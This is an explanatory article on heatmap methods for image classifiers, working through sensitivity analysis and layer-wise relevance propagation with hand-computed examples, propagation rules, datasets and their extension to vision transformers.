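# Comparing heatmap methods for image classifiers: do they show what the model uses, and does it use the object's shape?

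## Image classifiers, heatmaps and what is asked of them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "boat" or "pomeranian", to a picture. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from millions of numbers learned in training, not from rules a programmer wrote, so reading the code does not reveal why a picture got its label. A heatmap is one attempt to find out. It scores each pixel for its part in the decision and is usually displayed as a coloured image, with high-scoring pixels bright.

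There are dozens of ways to compute the scores, and two well-known ones work quite differently. Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by how much the network's output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output backward through the network until every pixel has a share. Researchers disagree about whether either kind of heatmap reflects what the network uses. They also disagree about whether networks use the object and its outline or the background that usually appears with it.

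### From pixels to class scores

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers. A common image size is 224 by 224, which makes 50,176 pixels with three colour values each. The network passes these numbers through a sequence of layers, and each layer consists of neurons, simple units that each compute a single number, the neuron's activation. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write the activation of neuron $j$ as

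$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here the $a_i$ are the activations in the layer below (for the first layer, the pixel values), $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The function $\sigma$ is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

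The absence of a feature can count as evidence, just as its presence can. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights of 0.5 and −3, and a bias of 1. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the second input drops to 0, the sum and the activation both become 2.

The last layer has one neuron per class. Its output is the class score (or logit), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

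$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Heatmap methods mostly work on the class score rather than the probability. One reason, given by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is that the probability of "boat" can rise because the scores of other classes fall, even when the evidence for a boat hasn't changed.

Much of the research on heatmaps concerns convolutional networks. Each neuron in a convolutional layer connects only to a small patch of the layer below, and the same small grid of weights, called a filter, is applied across the whole image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual sequence of filtering, the ReLU and often max pooling, which shrinks the map by keeping only the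 largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The paper's network had 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer and 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 activations at its top convolutional layer. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron is linked to every neuron in the layer below, then turned these maps into class scores. The second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the third to textures, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects, although one of the fifth layer's feature maps responded to the grass behind the objects.

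A vision transformer, a more recent design, cuts the image into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each square by a list of numbers. Every layer updates each square's list with information from all the others, in proportions called attention weights, which the network computes separately for each image. These weights can be displayed directly as a heatmap, but they make a poor one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of heatmap and related methods, cites work in which quite different attention patterns gave nearly identical predictions.

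Training sets the network's weights. An algorithm runs labelled images through the network and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the correct label more probable. It finds that direction from derivatives, which a procedure called backpropagation computes in one sweep from the output back toward the input. Continuing the sweep to the pixels gives the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, which is how much the score changes per unit change in that pixel while all the others stay fixed. If the derivative is 0.2, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002.

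This holds only for small changes. In the example above, the neuron with inputs of 2 and 1 is off, and a slight change to either input leaves it off. Both derivatives are therefore zero, even though the second input is what keeps the neuron off.

### What a heatmap explains

A heatmap is the same size as the image and holds one score per pixel. Each heatmap is for one image and one class score, so the same image has a different heatmap for every class. Samek and colleagues show this in their 2015 paper with a handwritten 3. The LRP heatmap for the class "9" marked the gap at the upper left, where a stroke would have closed the loop, as evidence against a 9, and the gap at the lower left as evidence for it, since a 9 has no stroke there either.

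A heatmap also does not summarise what the network has learned about a class in general. Other techniques attempt that, for instance by synthesising an image that maximises the class score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that such prototypes are of little use for finding out which features mattered in a given case. A classifier may typically recognise bicycles by their wheels and handlebars, but if it recognises one in a photograph where these are hidden, it must have used something else, perhaps the rider.

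Even for one image and one class, a heatmap could be meant to answer "Why husky?" or "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on which question heatmaps are for. Existing measures of heatmap quality mostly address the first.

Seven other methods turn up repeatedly in tests alongside sensitivity analysis and LRP:

- Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, sends a signal from a neuron back down to the pixels through the same filters in reverse, keeping only its positive part at each ReLU.
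- Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Striving for Simplicity*, is ordinary backpropagation except that it also discards negative values of the backward signal at each ReLU.
- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpret as a first estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.
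- SmoothGrad, by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the image many times over and averages the resulting sensitivity maps.
- Integrated Gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates derivatives along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, so that the scores add up to the difference in output between the two.
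- Grad-CAM weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its average derivative, adds the maps up, keeps the positive part and stretches the coarse result to the size of the image.
- Occlusion, also from Zeiler and Fergus, slides a grey square over the image and records how far the prediction falls at each position.

These methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A derivative shows which changes would make a picture more or less car-like, and Samek and colleagues argued in 2015 that this differs from showing which parts of the picture are evidence for a car.

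### Three questions about a boat on water

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a boat on open water "boat", and someone computes a heatmap for the "boat" score. The heatmap is plausible if it looks right to a person, who will probably expect the bright pixels to lie on the hull and the sail. It is faithful if it matches what the model uses. Whether the model uses the boat at all is a separate question about the classifier, and the answer doesn't depend on any heatmap.

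The answers can differ because boats usually appear on water. Training labels name the object but don't show where it is, so nothing in the training procedure favours the boat over the water as long as the predicted label is correct. A network could label many boat images correctly by detecting water. The water is part of the context, which means everything in the image outside the labelled object. Researchers call it a shortcut when a network relies on a feature that predicts the label but isn't part of the object.

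If a classifier recognizes boats by the surrounding water, a faithful heatmap will highlight the water, even though that looks like a failure. A heatmap that highlights the boat looks excellent but is wrong about that model. The second heatmap is arguably more dangerous because it would reassure people who ought to be worried. It looks the same as a faithful heatmap of a classifier that does use the boat.

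Samek and colleagues warned in 2015 that "a heatmap is not a segmentation mask". A segmentation mask marks which pixels belong to the object. For a handwritten 3, the mask covers the whole digit but leaves out the gaps on the left that distinguish it from an 8.

Despite this, plausibility was for years the main way to judge a new method. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 images and favoured maps whose highlights fell only on the object. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to compare against, and that the scattered specks in raw sensitivity maps might faithfully describe the network. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues explain that ground truth is hard to obtain because an expert would need to understand how the network decides before specifying the correct heatmap.

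*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Looking at a heatmap cannot establish whether it meets this definition, so experimenters have to alter the image or the model and observe the effect.

Interference can also test directly what a classifier uses. To find out whether their network located the object or just used its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of three test images with a grey square. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and with the ball still visible the top label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the model locates objects. That seems fair for these images, but three images cannot show how often a network depends on the object, and the same network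 contained the feature map for grass.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the three properties do not always occur together. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, they pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. In the strongest setting, the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. They then tried several ways of training a network to use the garment. To measure what the network used, they subtracted its accuracy on images with only the shortcut visible from its accuracy on images with only the garment visible.

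Training that pushed the heatmap onto the garment raised the garment's share of the scores by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer matched the label by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the garment masked out raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points and shifted the network's behaviour more clearly toward the garment, but it improved the look of the heatmaps less. In the strongest background setting, this masked training also lowered a faithfulness score for all six heatmap methods that Dembinsky and colleagues tried. A network that was trained in neither way and relied on the corner square could have highly faithful heatmaps, because they marked the square.

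This experiment uses artificial images, and its faithfulness score relies on one way of altering pixels, whose assumptions are disputable. But the gap between 14 points and 1.6 does not depend on that score, and it shows that a model with a better-looking heatmap does not necessarily behave better.

### The image collections

ImageNet is the standard image collection. Its best-known version, from a yearly competition, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, such as dog breeds. Each label applies to the whole image. The competition also included a task of drawing a rectangle around the object, but a rectangle can include a lot of background, such as the water around a boat.

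Separating an object from its context pixel by pixel requires outlines. Pascal VOC 2012 has them for 20 everyday categories, including boats, in 1,464 training images, 1,449 validation images and 1,456 test images. In *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2021) built ImageNet-S, which has outlines for nearly 50,000 ImageNet images in 919 categories. Annotators drew each outline with about 400 to 500 points. Of the 12,419 validation images, 11,294 contain only one of the categories, so it is usually clear which object the label refers to. They also found 296 images with wrong labels and 942 with missing ones.

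Gao and colleagues left out classes such as "bookshop", "valley" and "library" because nobody can outline them. It hardly makes sense to ask whether a model uses the object or the background for such classes. The same is true for SUN397 and MIT Places, two collections of scenes. Samek and colleagues observed in 2015 that cluttered pictures in these collections contain evidence almost everywhere.

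Experimenters also use much smaller images, chiefly the handwritten digits of MNIST and the 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They do so mainly because networks train faster on these images, which is especially useful for tests that require training many networks. In 2014 Springenberg and colleagues needed up to ten hours to train a network on CIFAR-10 and about four days to train one on ImageNet.

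## How sensitivity analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation score pixels

Both methods first run the image through the network and store every neuron's activation. They then pass numbers backward from one class score until every pixel has a number. In sensitivity analysis these numbers are derivatives, and in LRP they are portions of the class score.

The two can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows how. It has three inputs in place of pixels, two hidden neurons and one class score $S$:

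$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 3x_3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad S = 2h_1 - h_2$$

If the inputs are 2, 1 and 0, then $h_1$ is 3, $h_2$ is 1 and the score is 5. The zero means that this image lacks the feature $x_3$ represents.

### Sensitivity analysis

A colour pixel has three values, so it also has three derivatives. Sensitivity analysis combines them into a single score for pixel $p$:

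$$M_p = \left\| \left( \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{p,k}} \right)_{k \in \{\text{red, green, blue}\}} \right\|_q$$

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the overall size of a group of numbers, and $q$ selects which one. Simonyan and colleagues used $q = \infty$, which keeps the largest of the three absolute values. In 2015, Samek and colleagues tried both this and $q = 2$, which takes the square root of the sum of the squares. For derivatives of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, $q = \infty$ gives 0.20 and $q = 2$ gives about 0.23. Other versions just square the derivatives.

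Backpropagation computes the derivatives using a different rule for each type of layer. At a convolutional or fully connected layer, it finds a neuron's derivative by taking the derivative of each neuron it feeds into, multiplying it by the connecting weight, and adding up the results. At a max pooling layer, the derivative goes entirely to the neuron with the largest activation, because a slight change in the others would not alter the maximum. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the input was positive and becomes zero otherwise.

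In the small network, both hidden neurons are on. The derivative of the score is 2 with respect to $h_1$ and −1 with respect to $h_2$. Following the connections down to the inputs gives derivatives of 2 − 1 = 1 for $x_1$, 2 + 1 = 3 for $x_2$ and 2 × 3 = 6 for $x_3$. Squaring these derivatives gives 1, 9 and 36, so $x_3$ ranks first even though that feature is absent.

That ranking correctly shows which change would most affect the score. Raising $x_3$ from 0 to 1 takes the score from 5 to 11. But $x_3$ contributed nothing to the network's original score of 5, so the ranking will mislead someone who wants to know where that score came from.

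The same thing happens with photographs. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) computed both kinds of heatmap for a picture of a scooter. The sensitivity map gave high scores to the empty street, which is hardly evidence of a scooter, because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the "scooter" score. The LRP map highlighted only scooter-like structures. The example illustrates the difference between the methods, but it is a single picture, and Samek and Montavon helped to develop LRP, so it doesn't show how often the difference matters.

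They also give the simpler case of a classifier with no hidden layers, which computes $S = \sum_p x_p w_p$. The natural way to divide this score among the pixels is to give each pixel its own term, $x_p w_p$. Sensitivity analysis instead gives each pixel $w_p^2$, which doesn't depend on the pixel's value, so every image would have the same heatmap.

The norm also discards the sign of the derivative, so the heatmap doesn't distinguish a pixel that would raise the score if brightened from one that would lower it. Keeping the sign would solve only part of the problem, since a signed derivative still describes how the score would change if the pixel changed, not the evidence already in the picture.

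Derivatives hold only for small changes, so they can also give wrong estimates for larger ones. In the small network, the derivative for $x_1$ is 1, which suggests that lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 0 would reduce the output by 2. The output actually falls by 3, because $h_2$ switches off once $x_1$ drops below 1 and no longer offsets part of the decrease. The output therefore falls twice as much in the second half of the change as in the first.

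Deep networks have an enormous number of these switching points. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues cite a proof that the number of jumps in the derivative can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of layers. As a result, the derivative varies from place to place almost like random noise, an effect researchers call shattered gradients. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. The derivative of the "barbell" score in VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did.

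This explains much of the speckle in sensitivity maps. The specks are usually correct values of the derivative, but they hold only for very small changes to the image, and the next video frame may already differ by more than that.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, show how little of the class score the method accounts for. They start from a point $\xi$ that lies a tiny step $\delta$ away from the image, in the direction in which the score falls fastest. As long as the function is linear over that step,

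$$S(x) = S(\xi) + \sum_p \delta \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}\right)^2$$

The squared derivatives therefore divide up only the difference in score between two nearly identical images. In the small network with $\delta = 0.01$, they assign 0.46 of the score to the inputs and leave the other 4.54 unassigned. Montavon and colleagues conclude that the squared derivatives are meaningful only relative to one another.

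### Dividing the class score

In 2015 Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP is meant to account for the whole class score, so it starts by assigning that score to the output neuron as its relevance. It then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and sums the portions each of those neurons receives from the layer above. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

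The central requirement is conservation. If $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, then

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = S$$

for every layer, down to the pixels. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

A heatmap can conserve relevance and still be meaningless. Montavon and colleagues note that a method could satisfy conservation by giving every pixel an equal share of the score, or by giving the entire score to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues describe another rule that conserves relevance but gives every pixel the same sign as the score, so no pixel could count against a positive prediction. Whether a heatmap is meaningful therefore also depends on the propagation rule, the formula for dividing a neuron's relevance.

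The basic rule divides it in proportion to what each input contributed when the network classified the image. Input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, its activation times the connecting weight. If $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to neuron $j$, including the bias, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

In the small network, the relevances of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their contributions to the score, 6 and −1. The activation of $h_1$ consists of 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 6 splits into 4 and 2. The activation of $h_2$ consists of 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 and 1. The totals are 2 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$ and 0 for the absent feature $x_3$. They sum to the score of 5, so relevance is conserved. In a network of ReLUs without biases, relevances computed this way always equal gradient times input.

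The other layers are simpler. A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged, and max pooling sends it to the neuron with the largest activation. The method then adds up the relevance of each pixel's three colour values, which keeps the sign and makes a norm unnecessary. The method doesn't need derivatives, so, as Bach and colleagues note, it also works for activation functions that have none.

A nonzero bias prevents exact conservation because it absorbs a fraction $b_j/z_j$ of the neuron's relevance. For example, when the earlier neuron with weights of 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1 receives inputs of 2 and 0, half of its activation comes from the first input and half from the bias, so only half of its relevance reaches the inputs. An implementation can spread the remainder over the inputs if exact conservation matters.

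The same neuron shows a weakness of layer-wise relevance propagation that sensitivity analysis doesn't have. The input with weight −3 gets no relevance because its value is zero, even though its absence keeps the neuron on. The derivative used in sensitivity analysis, −3, does reflect this. Under the basic propagation rule, absence can count as evidence only if the network represents it by a nonzero number, so it matters how the pixels are coded. In the handwritten-digit experiment of Montavon and colleagues, black was −0.5 and white 1.5, so black pixels could receive relevance.

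### Rules for different problems

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron has contributions of 100 and −99.9, they add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 would split into 1,000 and −999. These portions still add up to 1, but they are so large that they would make most other values in the heatmap hard to see.

The epsilon rule, also by Bach and colleagues, limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

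$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the portions in the example shrink to 500 and −499.5. Some relevance is lost, because a neuron now passes on only a fraction $|z_j|/(|z_j|+\epsilon)$ of what it would pass on without $\epsilon$. Neurons whose contributions nearly cancel lose the most, which helps to reduce noise. If $\epsilon$ is very large, almost no relevance reaches the pixels, but a display that rescales the map will still show a pattern. Samek and colleagues tested values as far apart as 0.01 and 100.

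The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, so that they cannot cancel:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_{ij}^-$ is the same for negative contributions. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much weight the map gives to positive and negative contributions. (The 2015 papers write the rule with a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ is $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ there.) Samek and colleagues recommended this setting in 2016 partly because it gives sharp, good-looking heatmaps, which is a judgement about plausibility.

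The formula conserves relevance only at neurons with both positive and negative contributions. In the small network, $h_1$ has only positive ones, so with $\alpha = 2$ it would pass on twice the relevance it received. An implementation has to handle such neurons separately.

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule. For activations that are never negative, as after a ReLU, it becomes

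$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j$$

Only positive weights count, so if the class score is positive, no pixel can have negative relevance. The maps are stable and easy to read, but they leave out evidence against the class, and in a network with many layers they can depend very little on the later ones.

The gamma rule lies between the basic rule and z-plus. It favours positive weights without ignoring the negative ones:

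$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} R_j$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches z-plus. The sum in the denominator again includes the bias. Samek and colleagues show that the $\gamma$ rule amounts to a smoothed form of the chain rule that backpropagation uses to compute derivatives. It therefore reduces the noise from shattered gradients in one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs many.

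All five rules can be applied to the small network, with $h_1$ handled separately under the alpha-beta rule so that it passes on exactly what it receives:

| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_3 = 0$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared derivative | 1 | 9 | 36 | 46 |
| Basic LRP rule | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule, $\epsilon = 1$ | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | −3.33 | 8.33 | 0 | 5 |
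| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 2.56 | 2.44 | 0 | 5 |
| z-plus rule | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 5 |

Every LRP rule gives the absent feature zero, but the rules score the other features differently. The basic rule ranks $x_2$ first, z-plus ranks $x_1$ first, and the epsilon rule scores them equally. The alpha-beta rule treats $x_1$ as evidence against the class, because $x_1$ also feeds $h_2$, which lowers the score, and setting $\alpha = 2$ magnifies the influence of $x_1$ through $h_2$.

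We can compare these numbers with the effect of setting each input to zero on its own. Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero lowers the score from 5 to 2, while setting $x_3$ to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. By this test, $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter equally and $x_3$ does not matter, so the squared derivatives rank the inputs incorrectly, and the negative relevance that the alpha-beta rule gives $x_1$ is seriously misleading.

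But removal doesn't give a perfect answer either. Setting $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero alone lowers the score by 3 points, but setting both to zero lowers it by only 5, so no division of the score can give each input 3 points. An even split of 2.5 each might be fairest. The gamma rule comes close to that here only because of these particular weights.

### Where the rules come from

The first rules were largely heuristic. Bach and colleagues required conservation and then chose formulas that seemed reasonable. Montavon and colleagues tried to derive the rules from a general principle, which they called deep Taylor decomposition.

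A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus its derivatives times the distance from that point. To explain a class score this way, we start from a root point, an input at which the score is zero. Ideally, this is the same photograph with only the object removed, for instance with a building blurred out. The expansion then scores each pixel by multiplying the class score's derivative with respect to that pixel, taken at the root point, by the pixel's change in value from the root point to the photograph.

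For a whole network, searching for such a point is slow and may fail. The search can also end at an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original to a person but gets a completely different score. The difference between the two images would then not help explain the original score.

Montavon and colleagues therefore apply the expansion to one neuron at a time. They assume that the relevance of neuron $j$ is its activation times a positive constant, $R_j = a_j c_j$. To find a root, they reduce all the inputs with positive weights, in proportion to their size, until the neuron's activation reaches zero. Only the reduced inputs get relevance, each in proportion to $a_i w_{ij}^+$. Scaling these amounts to add up to $R_j$ gives the z-plus rule.

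In the small network, for example, $h_2$ computes $x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. Only $x_1$ has a positive weight, and reducing $x_1$ to 1 brings $h_2$ to zero, so all of the relevance of $h_2$ would go to $x_1$.

A different search for the root gives a different rule. If the inputs can take any value, the nearest root leads to the $w^2$ rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Pixels have a lowest possible value $l_i$ and a highest possible value $u_i$. Taking these limits into account gives what Montavon and colleagues call the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule:

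$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( z_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - u_{i'} w_{i'j}^- \right)} R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}^-$ is the negative part of the weight. Even a completely black pixel can receive relevance under this rule, which compares it with the bright pixel that could have been there.

They tested the rules on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. Each image contained two handwritten digits, and the network had to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. All the methods placed most of their scores on the correct digit, but sensitivity analysis also gave considerable scores to the empty image border. A Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of the relevance. The $w^2$ rule conserved the relevance but gave blurred maps that did not quite line up with the digits. The $z^{\mathcal B}$ maps were also blurred,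 but they lined up well and covered the whole digit.

Deep Taylor decomposition justifies the z-plus rule better than its appearance does, but the justification is limited. The proofs of conservation cover networks with a single hidden layer and biases that are zero or negative. Extending the method to deeper networks requires treating $c_j$ as constant, although it depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue in 2016 that this dependence is very weak. The theory also leaves open the choice of root point, and each choice produces its own rule, so the theory does not determine which rule to use.

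### Combining rules in one network

An LRP heatmap usually comes from a combination of rules, which researchers call a composite. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues consider the gamma rule suitable for the lower convolutional layers and the basic or epsilon rule for other layers. The layer that receives the pixels can have its own rule, such as $z^{\mathcal B}$, because pixel values are bounded, unlike hidden activations.

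The choice of rule for the lowest layers strongly affects how the map looks. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) ignored the weights below a chosen layer and instead spread each neuron's relevance evenly over the patch of the image it depended on. For the same network, image and prediction, this changed the map from showing individual edges to showing broader regions. Thin, crisp outlines in an LRP heatmap are therefore weak evidence on their own that the classifier uses outlines, because another reasonable choice of rules would blur them.

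LRP also requires a network made of layers for which rules exist, or one that can be converted into that form. Batch normalisation is a common obstacle. This operation shifts and rescales a neuron's summed input $z$, and after training it does so with fixed numbers:

$$z' = s\,\frac{z - \mu}{v} + t$$

Here $\mu$ and $v$ are a stored mean and standard deviation, and $s$ and $t$ are learned. If the operation directly follows a convolution, one can merge the two by replacing each weight $w$ with $sw/v$ and the bias $b$ with $s(b-\mu)/v + t$. The merged layer gives the same output as the original two steps, and the usual LRP rules apply to it.

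Merging does not change the heatmap under the basic rule, but it can under the gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules, because a negative $s$ turns positive weights into negative ones. Two implementations of the same classifier can therefore give identical predictions but different heatmaps.

LRP requires this extra work but runs quickly. Samek and colleagues computed about 204 LRP heatmaps per second on VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.4 for occlusion. One LRP heatmap took roughly three times as long as running the image through the network once.

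### Attention and softmax

The rules so far assume that a neuron multiplies activations by fixed weights. Vision transformers break this assumption. Each image patch produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, the network compares its query with the keys of all the patches, turns the results into attention weights with a softmax, and averages the values using those weights:

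$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. Both factors in $AV$ depend on the image, so it isn't obvious which should receive the relevance. The same is true of $QK^\top$.

One solution, CP-LRP, is to treat the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance flows through the values and the ordinary rules apply. This is simple and keeps most of the relevance. But none reaches the queries and keys, so the heatmap leaves out the computation that determined which patches to attend to. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations omitted even more, because they applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the fully connected layers between them.

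Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights as well. For a product of two activations, they give half of the relevance to each factor. The reasoning is that if either factor were zero, the whole product would vanish, so neither has a better claim than the other. An attention weight $A_{ji}$ then receives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}\, R(O_{jp})$$

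and the values receive the other half.

The softmax is harder because each attention weight depends on all the scores that go into it. Achtibat and colleagues linearise it at the actual input. If $x_i$ is a score before the softmax, $s_i$ the resulting attention weight, and $R_i$ the relevance that has arrived at that weight, the score gets

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \Big)$$

Suppose two patches have scores of 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight receives a relevance of 1, the first score receives 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.73 goes to a constant term, which absorbs relevance much as a bias does.

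Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because a softmax over $N$ scores outputs $1/N$ even when all the scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. They add that earlier attempts to force exact conservation through the softmax mostly caused severe numerical instability.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, are more critical of AttnLRP. In their tests, its softmax rule retained only 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% for constant attention weights, and they argue that its result is no longer a decomposition of the class score. However, on a standard vision transformer, the AttnLRP rule placed the heatmap's peak on the object more often.

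Losing 71% of the relevance is a failure if the scores are supposed to add up to the prediction, but it may be harmless if only the ranking of the pixels matters. Conservation is a poor test of whether a ranking is faithful.

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a patch's list of numbers and divides the result by its standard deviation. Linearising the division at the actual input would leave more than 99% of the relevance in the constant term. CP-LRP and AttnLRP avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant, so relevance passes through the division unchanged.

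Even with all these rules, the heatmaps of vision transformers are noisy unless the linear layers use the gamma rule, a choice that the derivations for attention do not determine. Achtibat and colleagues found that this choice mattered far more in their removal tests on images than the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP, and they describe adjusting $\gamma$ as crucial.

A transformer needs extra numbers that encode each patch's position, because attention alone ignores the order of the patches. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods for transformers also assign no relevance to this positional information, which violates conservation.

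### Transformers that still lack rules

Many newer vision transformers do not use standard attention. Swin restricts attention to small windows of patches and shifts the windows between layers. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before computing attention, MaxViT alternates between local and global attention, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear formula that needs less computation. MobileViT mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found that the released AttnLRP software has no specific rules for these designs. Of the seven transformers in their August 2026 comparison, they could apply AttnLRP as published to only one.

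If the software is run anyway, it can fail without any visible sign. Where it has no rule, it uses ordinary derivatives. This causes trouble at normalisation layers, because doubling all the inputs to such a layer leaves its output essentially unchanged. The inputs multiplied by their derivatives must then add up to zero, and so must the relevance passed down to earlier layers. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues report that the total relevance fell to zero on four of five newer transformers and rose to about three times the class score on the fifth, Swin. For all five, the heatmap's peak still fell on the object in at least 80% of the images, so looking at the maps or running a standard localisation test would not have revealed the problem.

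HiLRP (September 2026) fills most of these gaps. Nishankar and colleagues observe that the new designs combine the same four types of operation in different ways: multiplication by fixed weights, multiplication of two activations, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. One rule for each type covers Swin, PVT, MaxViT and EfficientViT. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends this idea by attaching rules to the elementary operations that the software records as the network runs, so a new type of layer built from familiar operations does not need a new rule.

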